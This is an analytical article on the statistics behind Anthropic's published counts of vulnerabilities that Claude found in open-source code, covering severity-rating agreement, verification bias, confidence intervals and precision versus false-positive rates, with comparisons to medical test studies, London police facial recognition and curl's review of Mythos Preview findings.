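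| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's ratings match the firms' exactly in 88.0 percent of cases and are within one level in 97.9 percent, almost the same as in April. Where they differ, Claude's rating was higher in 169 cases and lower in 56, so Claude tended to overrate. The errors are concentrated at the top of the scale. Of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, firms agreed on 170, or 56 percent, and rated most of the others high. A count of critical flaws based on Claude's ratings would therefore be much less reliable than readers would expect from the 88 percent match. A combined count of high and critical flaws would be far more reliable, at 1,430 by Claude's ratings and 1,411 by the firms'.

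The figure for agreement within one level contains very little information. The firms rated 1,813 of these findings critical, high or medium, so somebody who labelled every finding "high" without reading it would have been within one level 97.1 percent of the time.

How often Claude underrates severity is harder to measure. Of the 34 findings in its "low" row, firms rated three critical. That share is worrying, but the sample is too small for a reliable rate. Because Anthropic prioritises severe findings, this row will probably stay small unless the company has firms review more of the findings that Claude rates low.

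The table may also overstate how well Claude rates severity, because it includes only findings in the ledger. Anthropic gives priority to high and critical findings when it reports to maintainers. If it goes by the firm's rating, a finding that the firm has lowered is less likely to enter the ledger. The May figures are consistent with this. Of the real flaws that Claude had rated high or critical, reviewers agreed that 69 percent were high or critical (62.4 percent if false alarms are included), compared with 96 percent in the November table. Better models or better prompts could account for some of the difference. A cross-table of everything the firms have reviewed, with a column for findings they rejected, would help show how much of it comes from which findings enter the ledger.

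### A count with several assessors

Sometimes a single total combines ratings from different assessors. In a May post, Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 high or critical bugs. It used ratings from maintainers or security firms where it had them, and Claude's ratings for reports sent without review. Claude had rated 175 of those unreviewed reports high or critical, so about a third of the 530 apparently depended on the model's judgment alone. In the same post, Anthropic counted a further 827 confirmed vulnerabilities, rated in the same mixed way, that it had not yet disclosed.

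Anthropic explained the method next to the number, which many announcements don't do. But a mixed total is hard to compare over time. If firms later reviewed the 175 and lowered some ratings, the total would fall even though the bugs hadn't changed.

A count of serious findings should therefore state who rated them and how many still await human review. The May total of 6,202 would read "Claude rated 6,202 findings high or critical; human reviewers have not yet assessed 4,450 of them." The 530 would become two figures, about 355 that people had rated high or critical and 175 that only Claude had.

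Anthropic's dashboard now comes close to this. Readers can filter its counts by the severity that Claude, a firm or the maintainer assigned, and the filtered view shows how many findings the chosen assessors have not rated. The CVE list on the same page still shows one severity for each flaw without naming who assigned it.

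## What a human-checked sample can show about the rest

By 22 May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Anthropic used their verdicts to estimate how many of the 6,202 were really that severe. This method is sound when the reviewed findings are a random sample, because they then differ from the rest only by chance.

The accuracy of a random sample depends much more on how many items people check than on what share of the total they check. If the 6,376 candidates that firms had reviewed by November were a random sample, the 94.2 percent confirmation rate would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, even though firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. The number of unreviewed candidates is therefore not in itself a reason to distrust the rate. The bigger problem is that Anthropic does not pick candidates at random.

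### How candidates reach a reviewer

Anthropic gives priority to severe findings, and the May figures show how strongly. Firms had reviewed only about 148 of the 16,817 candidates that Claude rated medium or low, which is less than 1 percent. Reviewers had assessed 28 percent of those it rated high or critical. (The 148 comes from subtracting 1,752 from the 1,900 reviews in all. It is approximate because Anthropic's own staff assessed a few of the 1,752.)

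Some flaws are also easier to check than others. In their February 2026 search with Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic focused on memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. They chose these bugs because people can validate them "with relative ease". The program crashes, or a tool such as AddressSanitizer catches the error. A logic error, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, leaves the program running normally, so a reviewer has to work out what the program was supposed to do. A high confirmation rate among crashes is therefore weak evidence about logic errors. Anthropic does not say whether the firms in its later scan take the easy cases first, but they have a reason to, because they have to reproduce every issue.

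Maintainers who ask for direct disclosure also affect the sample, because findings in their code don't go through the firms. If these maintainers tend to run large, heavily tested projects, the firms will see too few candidates from such projects, where Claude may raise more false alarms.

Curl is one such heavily tested project. Its maintainer, Stenberg, found three false positives, one ordinary bug and one vulnerability among five findings from Mythos Preview. Garrity cites this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's August confirmation rate of 91.4 percent. If that rate applied equally to all projects, a batch of five findings would contain three or more false positives less than 1 percent of the time. But among 281 projects with five findings each, one or two would get a batch that bad by chance, and people are more likely to share a striking result than an ordinary one. The curl case is a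 reason to check whether the rate varies between projects, but it can't show that the overall rate is wrong.

The firms also reviewed candidates more slowly than new ones were added. Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of candidates grew by 11,813 and the number reviewed by 1,368. Even if the firms reviewed only new candidates in that period, they covered about 12 percent of them. A rate measured mostly on older findings may not hold for newer ones, some of which came from other Claude models.

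### Partial verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. They measure its accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way to tell who is ill. The reference standard may be expensive, painful or risky, so doctors often use it on only some patients. In prostate cancer screening, for example, men have a blood test for the protein PSA, and doctors recommend a biopsy only when the level is above a threshold. As *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out, this leaves researchers with little information about cancer in the men below the threshold.

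The resulting error is called partial verification bias. It arises when researchers analyse only the patients who got the reference standard, and those patients differ systematically from the ones who didn't. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in the journal *Biometrics*. The idea is to work out the share of ill patients separately for each test result, using the patients whom doctors did verify, and then apply each share to everyone with that result. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, and doctors biopsy most of those who test positive but few of the others:

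| Test result | People | Biopsied | Ill among those biopsied | Estimated ill among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 200 | 160 | 120 (75%) | 150 |
| Negative | 800 | 40 | 4 (10%) | 80 |

Researchers who looked only at the biopsied patients would conclude that the test had detected 120 of 124 ill people, or 97 percent. The corrected estimate is that it detected 150 of 230, or 65 percent. The first figure is higher because doctors rarely biopsied the ill people whom the test missed.

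However, the share of positive results that were right is 75 percent both before and after the correction. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that this share stays unbiased if the decision to verify depends only on the test result. If doctors also consider other information, such as symptoms or medical history, the share can be biased too.

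Claude's severity rating can be treated as the test result here, and human review as the biopsy. If reviewers picked findings at random within a severity group, selecting by severity would not bias the confirmation rate for that group. It could bias the overall rate, because reviewers mostly saw findings from the top groups. Pogorelec reports a warning from the software company Echo that the 1,900 candidates reviewed by May were probably not a random sample, so the 90.8 percent confirmation rate might reflect "how good the best candidates were and little else".

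Begg and Greenes's method gives a rough check on whether reviewing severe findings first inflated the published confirmation rate. In May, reviewers had confirmed 90.6 percent of the findings they checked that Claude rated high or critical. By subtraction, they had confirmed about 139 of the 148 that it rated lower, or 94 percent. Applying each rate to all the findings in its group, including the unchecked ones, gives an overall rate of about 93 percent, slightly above the published one. Echo was right that the sample was not random, but the May counts give no sign that this inflated the rate.

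This check relies on the 148 being typical of the 16,817 lower-rated candidates, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why reviewers looked at those ones. If they were mostly crashes that a firm could reproduce in minutes, the corrected rate is too high as well. de Groot and colleagues warn that researchers cannot test this assumption with the data they have, because the information that would reveal a problem is missing. The simulation study that gives the prostate example also found correction methods like this one inadequate when there are few false negatives, and the estimate for the lower-rated candidates depends on about nine rejections.

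### The May projection

Anthropic based its projection on the following counts, all for findings that Claude had rated high or critical:

| Group | Count | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Claude | 6,202 | |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 100% |
| Judged real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Judged real and rated high or critical by reviewers | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Not yet reviewed | 4,450 | |

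Multiplying 6,202 by 62.4 percent gives about 3,870, which Anthropic rounded to "nearly 3,900" severe vulnerabilities. This was the right percentage to use, because the 90.6 percent rate, which would have given about 5,600, includes real bugs that reviewers considered minor. Anthropic stated its main condition, that the rates among reviewed findings would continue to hold, but did not give a range.

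If the 1,752 were a random sample, the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion would supply one:

√(0.624 × 0.376 / 1,752) ≈ 0.0116

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 2.3 points, so it runs from roughly 60 to 65 percent. For all 6,202 findings, that means between about 3,730 and 4,010 severe vulnerabilities. (A further adjustment for having checked more than a quarter of the group would narrow the range slightly.)

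This range accounts only for sampling error, the chance variation in which findings a random sample includes. It doesn't account for reviewers choosing findings that were easier to confirm, or for mistakes in their verdicts. Reviewing more findings in the same way would narrow the range without fixing either problem. For example, checking ten times as many of the easiest findings would give a more precise estimate, but only for easy findings.

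The bounds without any assumption about the 4,450 unreviewed findings are much wider. If none of them were severe, the total would be the 1,094 that reviewers had already confirmed. If all of them were, it would be 1,094 plus 4,450, or 5,544. Neither extreme is plausible, but the May counts alone can't exclude them. Values in between show how much the total depends on the unreviewed findings:

| Assumed share of the 4,450 that are severe | Total severe |
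|---|---|
| 0% | 1,094 |
| 31% (half the reviewed rate) | 2,483 |
| 47% (three quarters of it) | 3,178 |
| 62.4% (the same rate) | 3,873 |
| 80% | 4,654 |
| 100% | 5,544 |

It's unclear whether the selection raised or lowered the rate. The remaining findings are probably weaker if reviewers began with those that came with a working demonstration, but could be stronger if reviewers began with those Claude rated critical. In the November comparison of ratings, firms gave a high or critical rating to 93 percent of the findings that Claude rated critical and 97 percent of those it rated high, though that comparison covers only findings in the ledger.

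In May, Anthropic could reasonably have concluded that there were "at least 2,000" severe findings, a much safer claim than "nearly 3,900". For the total to reach 2,000, only 906 of the 4,450 unreviewed findings need to be severe. That is 20 percent, about a third of the rate among reviewed findings, so the true total would be lower only if reviewers had chosen very favourably. The higher figure depended on unreviewed findings being severe about as often as reviewed ones.

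These totals leave out severe flaws that Claude rated medium or low, so the upper bound of 5,544 applies to the 6,202 findings and not to the whole scan.

### From August to November

Anthropic's confirmation rate rose from 91.4 percent on 26 August to 94.2 percent on 2 November. A reader might conclude that Claude had become more accurate, but the counts that EconoTimes printed for the two dates don't support that:

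| | 26 August | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 5,008 | 6,376 | +1,368 |
| Confirmed | 4,576 | 6,009 | +1,433 |
| Reviewed but not confirmed | 432 | 367 | −65 |

Dividing the new confirmations by the new reviews gives a confirmation rate of 105 percent. New reviews alone can't produce a rate above 100 percent, so Anthropic or the firms must have revised earlier entries. At least 65 of the 432 findings that were unconfirmed in August had been either confirmed or removed from the count by November.

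Such changes can be legitimate. Firms may have corrected mistaken rejections, and some of the 432 may have been waiting for a final verdict. Anthropic may also have removed duplicate and withdrawn findings, as it did from its reporting totals, but it does not mention the reviewed or confirmed findings in its note in *About this dashboard*.

The explanation matters because very different histories fit the same totals. In each of these invented ones, firms have reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 by November:

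| What happened to the earlier entries | Confirmed among earlier reviews | Confirmed among new reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Firms reversed 183 rejections | 4,759 of 5,008 | 1,250 of 1,368 (91.4%) |
| Anthropic dropped 200 rejected findings from the count | 4,576 of 4,808 | 1,433 of 1,568 (91.4%) |
| Firms reversed 65 rejections | 4,641 of 5,008 | 1,368 of 1,368 (100%) |

If firms reversed 183 rejections, or if Anthropic dropped 200, Claude's new findings were no better than its old ones and the entire rise came from revisions. If firms reversed only 65, every new finding was real. A mixture is also possible, as are far more revisions in both directions.

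From May to August, reviews rose by 3,108 and confirmations by 2,850, a rate of 91.7 percent, which looks more plausible. But that rate doesn't prove that the earlier entries stayed the same, since revisions can cancel out or be too few to produce an impossible result.

Anthropic could make many of these revisions visible by publishing a table with each update that shows how many of the candidates discovered in each month the firms had reviewed, confirmed and rejected. If rejections among April's candidates fell from 70 to 40 between two updates while the reviewed total stayed at 800, readers would know that firms had changed at least 30 verdicts. If the reviewed total also fell by 30, removals would be the more likely cause. New reviews could still hide some reversals, so the table should have a separate column for changed verdicts.

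Monthly counts would also show whether a higher confirmation rate came from recent findings, as one would expect if a newer model were more accurate. Readers could also use them to check the May projection. As firms reviewed more of the original 6,202 findings, each assessment would narrow the gap between the lower and upper bounds by one, and readers could see whether the 62.4 percent rate held. Anthropic's dashboard can already filter findings by discovery date, so much of the necessary data must exist.

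### A random audit

A lab can learn about its unreviewed findings by reviewing a sample of them. An example comes from a study of the elbow extension test, which uses a patient's ability to straighten the arm to rule out a fracture. Under the study's rules, patients who failed the test were supposed to get an X-ray and those who passed were supposed to get a follow-up phone call, but 181 patients who passed were X-rayed anyway. De Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to estimate how many fractures would have been found if everyone who passed had been X-rayed. Their estimate of the share of passes that were correct was lower than the study had reported, and below the 97 percent that doctors wanted.

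A lab could draw a random audit sample from its unreviewed findings. It should stratify the sample by severity, drawing a separate random sample from each severity group. Otherwise most of the reviews would go to the largest group, and the smaller groups would get too few for a useful estimate.

The number of reviews needed in each group depends on the margin of error the lab will accept:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

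Here p is the expected share of findings that are real or severe, and e is the margin of error. The safest choice for p is 0.5 because it gives the largest sample. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula then gives 385 reviews.

Using the May counts, the audit could sample 385 of the 4,450 unreviewed findings that Claude had rated high or critical and 385 of the roughly 16,670 it had rated lower, for a total of 770 reviews. Firms completed about 32 reviews a day between May and August, and the reviewed total grew by about 20 a day between August and November. At those rates, the audit would take the firms between three and a half and five and a half weeks.

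Suppose firms found that 200 of the 385 in the higher group, or 52 percent, were in fact high or critical. With a margin of 5 points, between about 2,090 and 2,530 of the 4,450 would be severe. Adding the 1,094 already confirmed gives a total of about 3,180 to 3,630. That range is a tenth as wide as the one from 1,094 to 5,544, and it doesn't assume that the unreviewed findings resemble those that reviewers chose earlier.

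To get an overall rate for the unreviewed findings, the lab would weight each group's rate by the group's size. If 85 percent of the higher group and 70 percent of the lower group were real, the overall rate would be 73 percent, because the lower group is almost four times as large. A simple average of the two rates would give 77.5 percent.

The sample from the lower group would also provide evidence about severe flaws that Claude had underrated. If firms found no severe flaws among the 385 findings, the lab could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.8 percent of the group, or about 130 findings, were severe. The group could still include many severe flaws, so a lab that wanted stronger reassurance would need a bigger sample from it.

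The main objection to an audit is that reviewers are scarce, as Anthropic acknowledged again in October. Reviewing randomly chosen minor bugs would leave firms less time for potentially critical ones. But half of the 770 reviews would go to findings that Claude had rated high or critical, which the firms would want to review eventually. Only the other 385 would divert reviewers from that work, and they would take two to three weeks at the same pace. Any real bugs among them would still be worth reporting.

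The lab must also keep reviewers from replacing difficult findings with easier ones, because that would bring back the bias the audit is meant to remove. A finding that a firm cannot resolve should stay in the sample, marked as unresolved. If 30 of the 385 findings remained unresolved, the lab could report two rates, one counting all 30 as real and the other counting none of them. The two rates would differ by about 8 percentage points.

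## Precision and the false-positive rate

A confirmation rate, even from a perfectly random audit, describes only the items the model flagged. It doesn't show how much harmless code the model left unflagged or how many flaws it missed. Statisticians measure each of these separately, but security companies often report one measure under the name of another, which can change a reported error rate a thousandfold.

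### Four measures from one table

Suppose a tool checks a million functions (blocks of code that each do one job) and flags 1,000 of them, of which 900 are truly flawed. Suppose also that the code contains 2,000 flawed functions in all, a number that nobody would know in practice. Every function then belongs to one of four groups:

| | Flawed | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 1,000 |
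| Not flagged | 1,100 (false negatives) | 997,900 (true negatives) | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Each of the four measures divides one of these groups by a row total or a column total:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 900 / 1,000 | 90% | What share of the flagged functions are flawed? |
| False discovery rate | 100 / 1,000 | 10% | What share of the flagged functions are harmless? |
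| False-positive rate | 100 / 998,000 | 0.01% | What share of the harmless functions did the tool flag? |
| Recall | 900 / 2,000 | 45% | What share of the flawed functions did the tool flag? |

The same 100 false alarms therefore give an error rate of 10 percent or 0.01 percent, and both figures are correct. Someone who has to read the 1,000 reports will waste time on one in ten of them, but the 0.01 percent figure would lead them to expect far fewer. In a search for anything rare, the false-positive rate almost always looks small because nearly all the items are harmless. Even if the tool had flagged 1,000 functions and been wrong about every one, its false-positive rate would have been only 0.1 percent.

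Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the code:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of all functions that are flawed, which is 0.2 percent in the example. If the same tool searches a heavily tested program of the same size with only 20 flawed functions, and its recall and false-positive rate stay the same, it finds 9 of them and again raises about 100 false alarms. Its precision falls from 90 percent to 8 percent. Low prevalence may partly explain why three of Mythos Preview's five findings in curl were false alarms, while the overall confirmation rate was above 90 percent.

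### Why an open-ended search has no false-positive rate

Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate for Anthropic's open-source scan, because there is no agreed count of harmless items. The items could be functions, lines, files, or the paths that data can take through a program. If the million functions in the example contained 20 million lines in 50,000 files, 100 false alarms would give a rate of 0.01 percent by function, 0.0005 percent by line and up to 0.2 percent by file, so a lab could choose the unit that gave the lowest rate. Some flaws don't fit any of these units, because they come from the interaction between two functions that are each harmless on their own.

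A model that searches code freely doesn't give a verdict on every item. It follows leads and may never read some of the code, so the unflagged code can include both code it examined and code it skipped. Nobody has established that all the unflagged code is harmless, and nobody could do so for a large program.

Recall is unknown because its denominator includes flaws that nobody has found. If the million functions had 50,000 flaws instead of 2,000, the false-positive rate would still be about 0.01 percent, but recall would fall from 45 percent to under 2 percent. When other people find flaws in code that a model has already searched, their findings show that the model missed some flaws, but not how many remain.

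Researchers can measure precision and the false-positive rate on code whose flaws are already known, such as a mix of flawed functions and their corrected versions. The results don't transfer directly to real software, because flaws usually make up a much larger share of a test set than of ordinary code. Precision will therefore tend to be higher in the test.

### One name for several measures

Anthropic's dashboard gives 94.2 percent as Claude's "true positive rate". The figure is precision among the findings that firms reviewed, so the false discovery rate is 5.8 percent. In statistics, however, "true positive rate" means recall, so a reader with statistical training could conclude that Claude finds 94 percent of the vulnerabilities in the code it searches. Anthropic defines the term in its glossary, but a reader who thinks they already know what it means is unlikely to look it up.

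Xint, a company that sells an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, advertises a false-positive rate below 25 percent. *Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) explains how the company calculates it. Researchers try to build a proof of concept, a demonstration that triggers the flaw, for each finding that the tool rates most severe. This usually takes 15 to 20 minutes. They then divide the number of successes by the number of findings tested and call the result the "true positive rate", as Anthropic does.

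In one scan, the tool searched 600,000 lines of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, and flagged 411 possible vulnerabilities, 17 of which it rated critical. A researcher reproduced 14 of the 17, and Leano reports the three failures as "an FP rate of 18%". This is a false discovery rate for the critical findings only. It excludes the other 394, so anywhere from 14 to 408 of the 411 could be real, a precision of between 3 and 99 percent. Dividing the three failures by the 600,000 lines would give 0.0005 percent, which is closer to a false-positive rate in the statistical sense but would be useless to a customer.

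Leano publishes the counts and acknowledges that false positives may not be spread evenly across severity levels, but his comparison with older tools is less careful. He writes that false positives can be over 80 percent "of total findings" for static analysis tools, which check code without running it. That figure covers all of a tool's findings, while Xint's covers only its top-rated ones, so the comparison doesn't show that Xint raises fewer false alarms overall.

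The samples are small, too. Leano describes two more scans, one with 4 false positives among 21 findings and one with 6 among 27. Together, the three scans had 13 false positives among 65 findings, or 20 percent. Even if these findings were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 31 percent, so they don't establish that the rate is below 25 percent.

A failed reproduction also doesn't prove that a finding was false. Leano argues that a tool should not aim for zero false positives, because if it reports only reproducible bugs, it will miss others that should be fixed, such as flaws that are dangerous only in certain configurations. By his argument, some of the three OpenSSL findings that failed to reproduce could still be worth a maintainer's attention.

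Companies sometimes compare false-positive rates without giving the rates themselves. In its May update, Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview at a false-positive rate that Cloudflare's team considered "better than human testers". The team probably meant the share of reports that were wrong, since human testers don't count the harmless code they pass over either. But readers can't tell whether the model was wrong in 2 percent of its reports and the testers in 3 percent, or the model in 20 percent and the testers in 50. They also can't tell whether the testers searched the same systems, or whether the 2,000 bugs include the false alarms.

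In April, Schneier and Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had not said how often the model flagged harmless code. They also asked for the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, and mentioned research in which similar models caught nearly every real bug but also reported flaws in patched, correct code. Their complaint therefore covered a count of false positives, a false discovery rate, and a false-positive rate on code known to be harmless.

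Anthropic has since published enough to calculate the count and the false discovery rate, but only for reviewed findings. Reviewers had not confirmed 174 of the 1,900 findings they had reviewed by 22 May, and 367 of the 6,376 they had reviewed by 2 November. If the unreviewed candidates are no worse than the reviewed ones, about 2,200 of the 37,966 candidates are false alarms. That assumption is uncertain because Anthropic did not choose which candidates to review at random. Schneier and Lie contrasted a model that changes the game with one that "generates thousands of false alarms", but at this scale a model with 94 percent precision could do both. The dashboard still has no figure for recall or for how often Claude flags code known to be correct.

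### The facial recognition dispute in London

Items are easier to count in live facial recognition than in a search of code, because the police record how many faces the cameras scan. This lets the police calculate a false-positive rate, but they and their critics have argued since 2019 about whether it is the right measure.

Between 2016 and 2019 the Metropolitan Police (the Met) held ten trials in which software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, mostly of wanted people. When a face was similar enough to a picture on the list, the software sent an alert to officers in a control room. If they found the match credible, a team on the street tried to stop the person and check their identity. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, two academics at the University of Essex, observed the last six trials. The software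 raised 46 alerts. They left out three from before the street teams were in place and one repeat alert for the same person, and analysed the other 42:

| What happened after the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but failed, usually because of the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

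The eight verified matches are 19 percent of the 42 alerts. News outlets reported the other 81 percent as errors, as in MIT Technology Review's headline *London police’s face recognition system gets it wrong 81% of the time*. But Fussey and Murray had warned in a footnote that these eight were the only matches verified as correct, not necessarily the only correct ones. Nobody checked the identity of 20 of the people flagged, so the share of correct alerts could be anywhere from 19 percent, if none of the 20 were on the watchlist, to 67 percent, if all were. Most of the 16 matches that officers rejected were probably wrong, but the officers were poor judges, since identity checks confirmed only eight of the 26 matches they found credible.

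Officers stopped 22 people, of whom 14 (64 percent) were the wrong person. This is the relevant rate for anyone concerned about mistaken stops. An evaluation of similar trials in South Wales had defined a false positive as an alert that the human operators judged incorrect. That definition gives the Met a rate of 38 percent (16 of 42) but excludes the 14 mistaken stops. Fussey and Murray described their own results as "verified correct" and "verified incorrect" matches instead of "true positives" and "false positives".

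The Met had declined to respond to a draft of the report. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that after publication Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner, called the report's tone "negative and unbalanced" and insisted that the trials had succeeded. The Met preferred to divide errors by the total number of faces processed, which gave an error rate of 0.1 percent. MIT Technology Review noted that the Met had not shared its method.

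When the Met began regular use of the technology after the trials, its senior technologist again cited one false alert per 1,000 faces, the news site DIGIT reported. Police also claimed that the cameras identified 70 percent of suspects, a figure for recall. The public had now heard that the system was right 19 percent of the time, wrong 0.1 percent of the time, and able to find 70 percent of its targets.

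These figures are compatible. The Essex report doesn't give the number of faces scanned, but if it were 34,000 and 34 of the 42 alerts were wrong, the system would have made an error on 0.1 percent of faces and in 81 percent of alerts.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) objected that the Met's measure leaves out correct matches. By 2023 the Met was quoting a rate of 0.017 percent, and the group pointed out that a deployment with 100,000 faces, 17 false matches and no true ones would have the same rate. It instead reported that about 85 percent of all the Met's matches since 2016 had been false. That figure was out of date, because 95 of the 150 false matches came from the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, when the Met used an older algorithm. The group also listed 38 false matches for the six trials that Fussey and Murray observed, although identity checks had proved only 14 of them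 wrong.

The Met's results have since improved by either measure. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the force scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and raised 10 false alerts, a rate of 0.0003 percent. Parliament's research office, POST, puts the total at 2,077 alerts, so 99.5 percent were true. For the calendar year 2025, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts, also from more than three million faces. The local news site South East Londoner found that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025, though the 2020 figure appears to rest on only eight alerts.

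But two trials that ended up with almost the same false-positive rate show how little it can reveal about precision:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 1 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| All Met deployments, 2024–25 | Over 3 million | 2,067 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
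| Croydon pilot | Over 470,000 | At least 173 | 1 | 0.0002% | Under 1% |
| Railway stations, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The Metropolitan Police attached cameras to lampposts in Croydon, a south London borough, for six months. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert, and SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests. (The table assumes that each arrest followed a separate correct alert.) The British Transport Police, which patrols the railways, had one false alert and no correct ones in its trial, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that by late September the railway trial had scanned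 more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000. It had produced only one false match and had not led directly to any arrests.

Perhaps few people on the railway watchlist passed the cameras, or perhaps the software missed them. The results don't show which, because nobody knows who walked past undetected. To measure recall, testers need to know which people on the watchlist passed the cameras. The Met's early trials had a second watchlist for this purpose, with pictures of police officers and technical staff. In a later test, the National Physical Laboratory found a "True Positive Identification Rate" of 89 percent, according to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*. The term means recall here, but Anthropic uses nearly the same label for a different measure.

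The laboratory measured a false-positive rate of 0.017 percent with the software's threshold, the similarity score needed for an alert, set at 0.6. At that rate, scanning three million faces would produce about 500 false alerts, roughly fifty times as many as the Met recorded. One likely reason is that the Met typically uses a stricter threshold of 0.64. A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people, so a force can lower its false-positive rate without improving its software.

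Precision is only as reliable as the records of which alerts were true. Big Brother Watch wrote in 2023 that its observers had seen people trigger an alert without officers stopping them, and that the Met had sometimes recorded these matches as true anyway. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has separate columns for confirmed alerts, unconfirmed alerts, arrests and faces seen, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need. On 29 December 2025, the force scanned 34,400 faces in the city centre and had 11 alerts, ten confirmed as true and one listed as true but unconfirmed.

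A High Court ruling in April 2026 did not settle the dispute over accuracy. Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped after the software confused him with his brother, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy and lost. The Met's commissioner said the judgment showed that "fairness, accuracy and accountability" were part of the system's design. But Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, stated that the case was not about the "merits and demerits" of the technology, and ruled on whether the policy gave officers too much discretion.

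### When a false-positive rate is the right measure

The false-positive rate is useful to people who are not on a watchlist because it gives the chance that walking past a camera will trigger an alert. At the Met's rate for 2024–25, that chance was about one in 300,000. An officer who has just received an alert needs the precision instead, which is the chance that the person is really on the list.

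Comparisons between groups also require a false-positive rate. Eight of the ten people whom the Met's system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing, while the Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That share alone can't show whether the software was more likely to wrongly flag a Black passer-by than a white one. To find out, the Met would have to divide the false alerts in each group by the number of people from that group who walked past. If 80 percent of the passers-by had been Black, an unbiased system would be expected to produce the same split.

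The rate also helps with planning, because multiplying it by the number of harmless items gives the expected number of false alarms. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the Home Office tested facial recognition at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025 with a target "false alert rate" of 0.1 percent. The system met the target, scanning about 7,500 faces without an incorrect alert. At the target rate, the Met could raise 3,000 false alerts in a year of three million faces, more than its 2,067 true ones.

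Software companies can use a false-positive rate when a model checks a countable set of items and gives a verdict on each. Suppose a company uses a model to check every change its programmers propose, and blocks the changes the model flags. In a month with 10,000 changes, 50 contain a vulnerability. The model catches 40 of these and wrongly flags 199 of the 9,950 clean changes. The false-positive rate is 2 percent, which is the chance that a programmer's clean change is needlessly delayed. But 83 percent of the 239 alerts the security team reads are false. A maintainer who receives vulnerability reports from an AI lab is in the same position as the security team, and needs to know what share of those reports will be wrong.

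## Who confirms a finding, and what bug bounty triage records

The share of reports counted as wrong depends on who judges them. "Confirmed" may mean that a finding passed a check by a model, a hired security firm or a maintainer, and these checks involve different tests and different knowledge of the software. curl's maintainers have published their verdicts on two batches of findings that Claude had labelled as vulnerabilities, and they disagreed with most of the labels in each batch.

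### Two batches of findings at curl

In early May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl and sent the project the results. The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg called the word "confirmed" a little amusing, since the AI had confirmed them by itself. Curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. The team classed another as an ordinary bug and the other three as false positives, because those three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions.

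The model may well have been right about how the code behaves in those three cases. But the library's documentation covers that behaviour, and curl's team doesn't treat a documented limit as a flaw. Someone who only tried to reproduce the behaviour could have confirmed all three.

The same report described about twenty ordinary bugs, with "barely any false positives" among them. In this scan, the model was much better at finding bugs than at recognising which were vulnerabilities.

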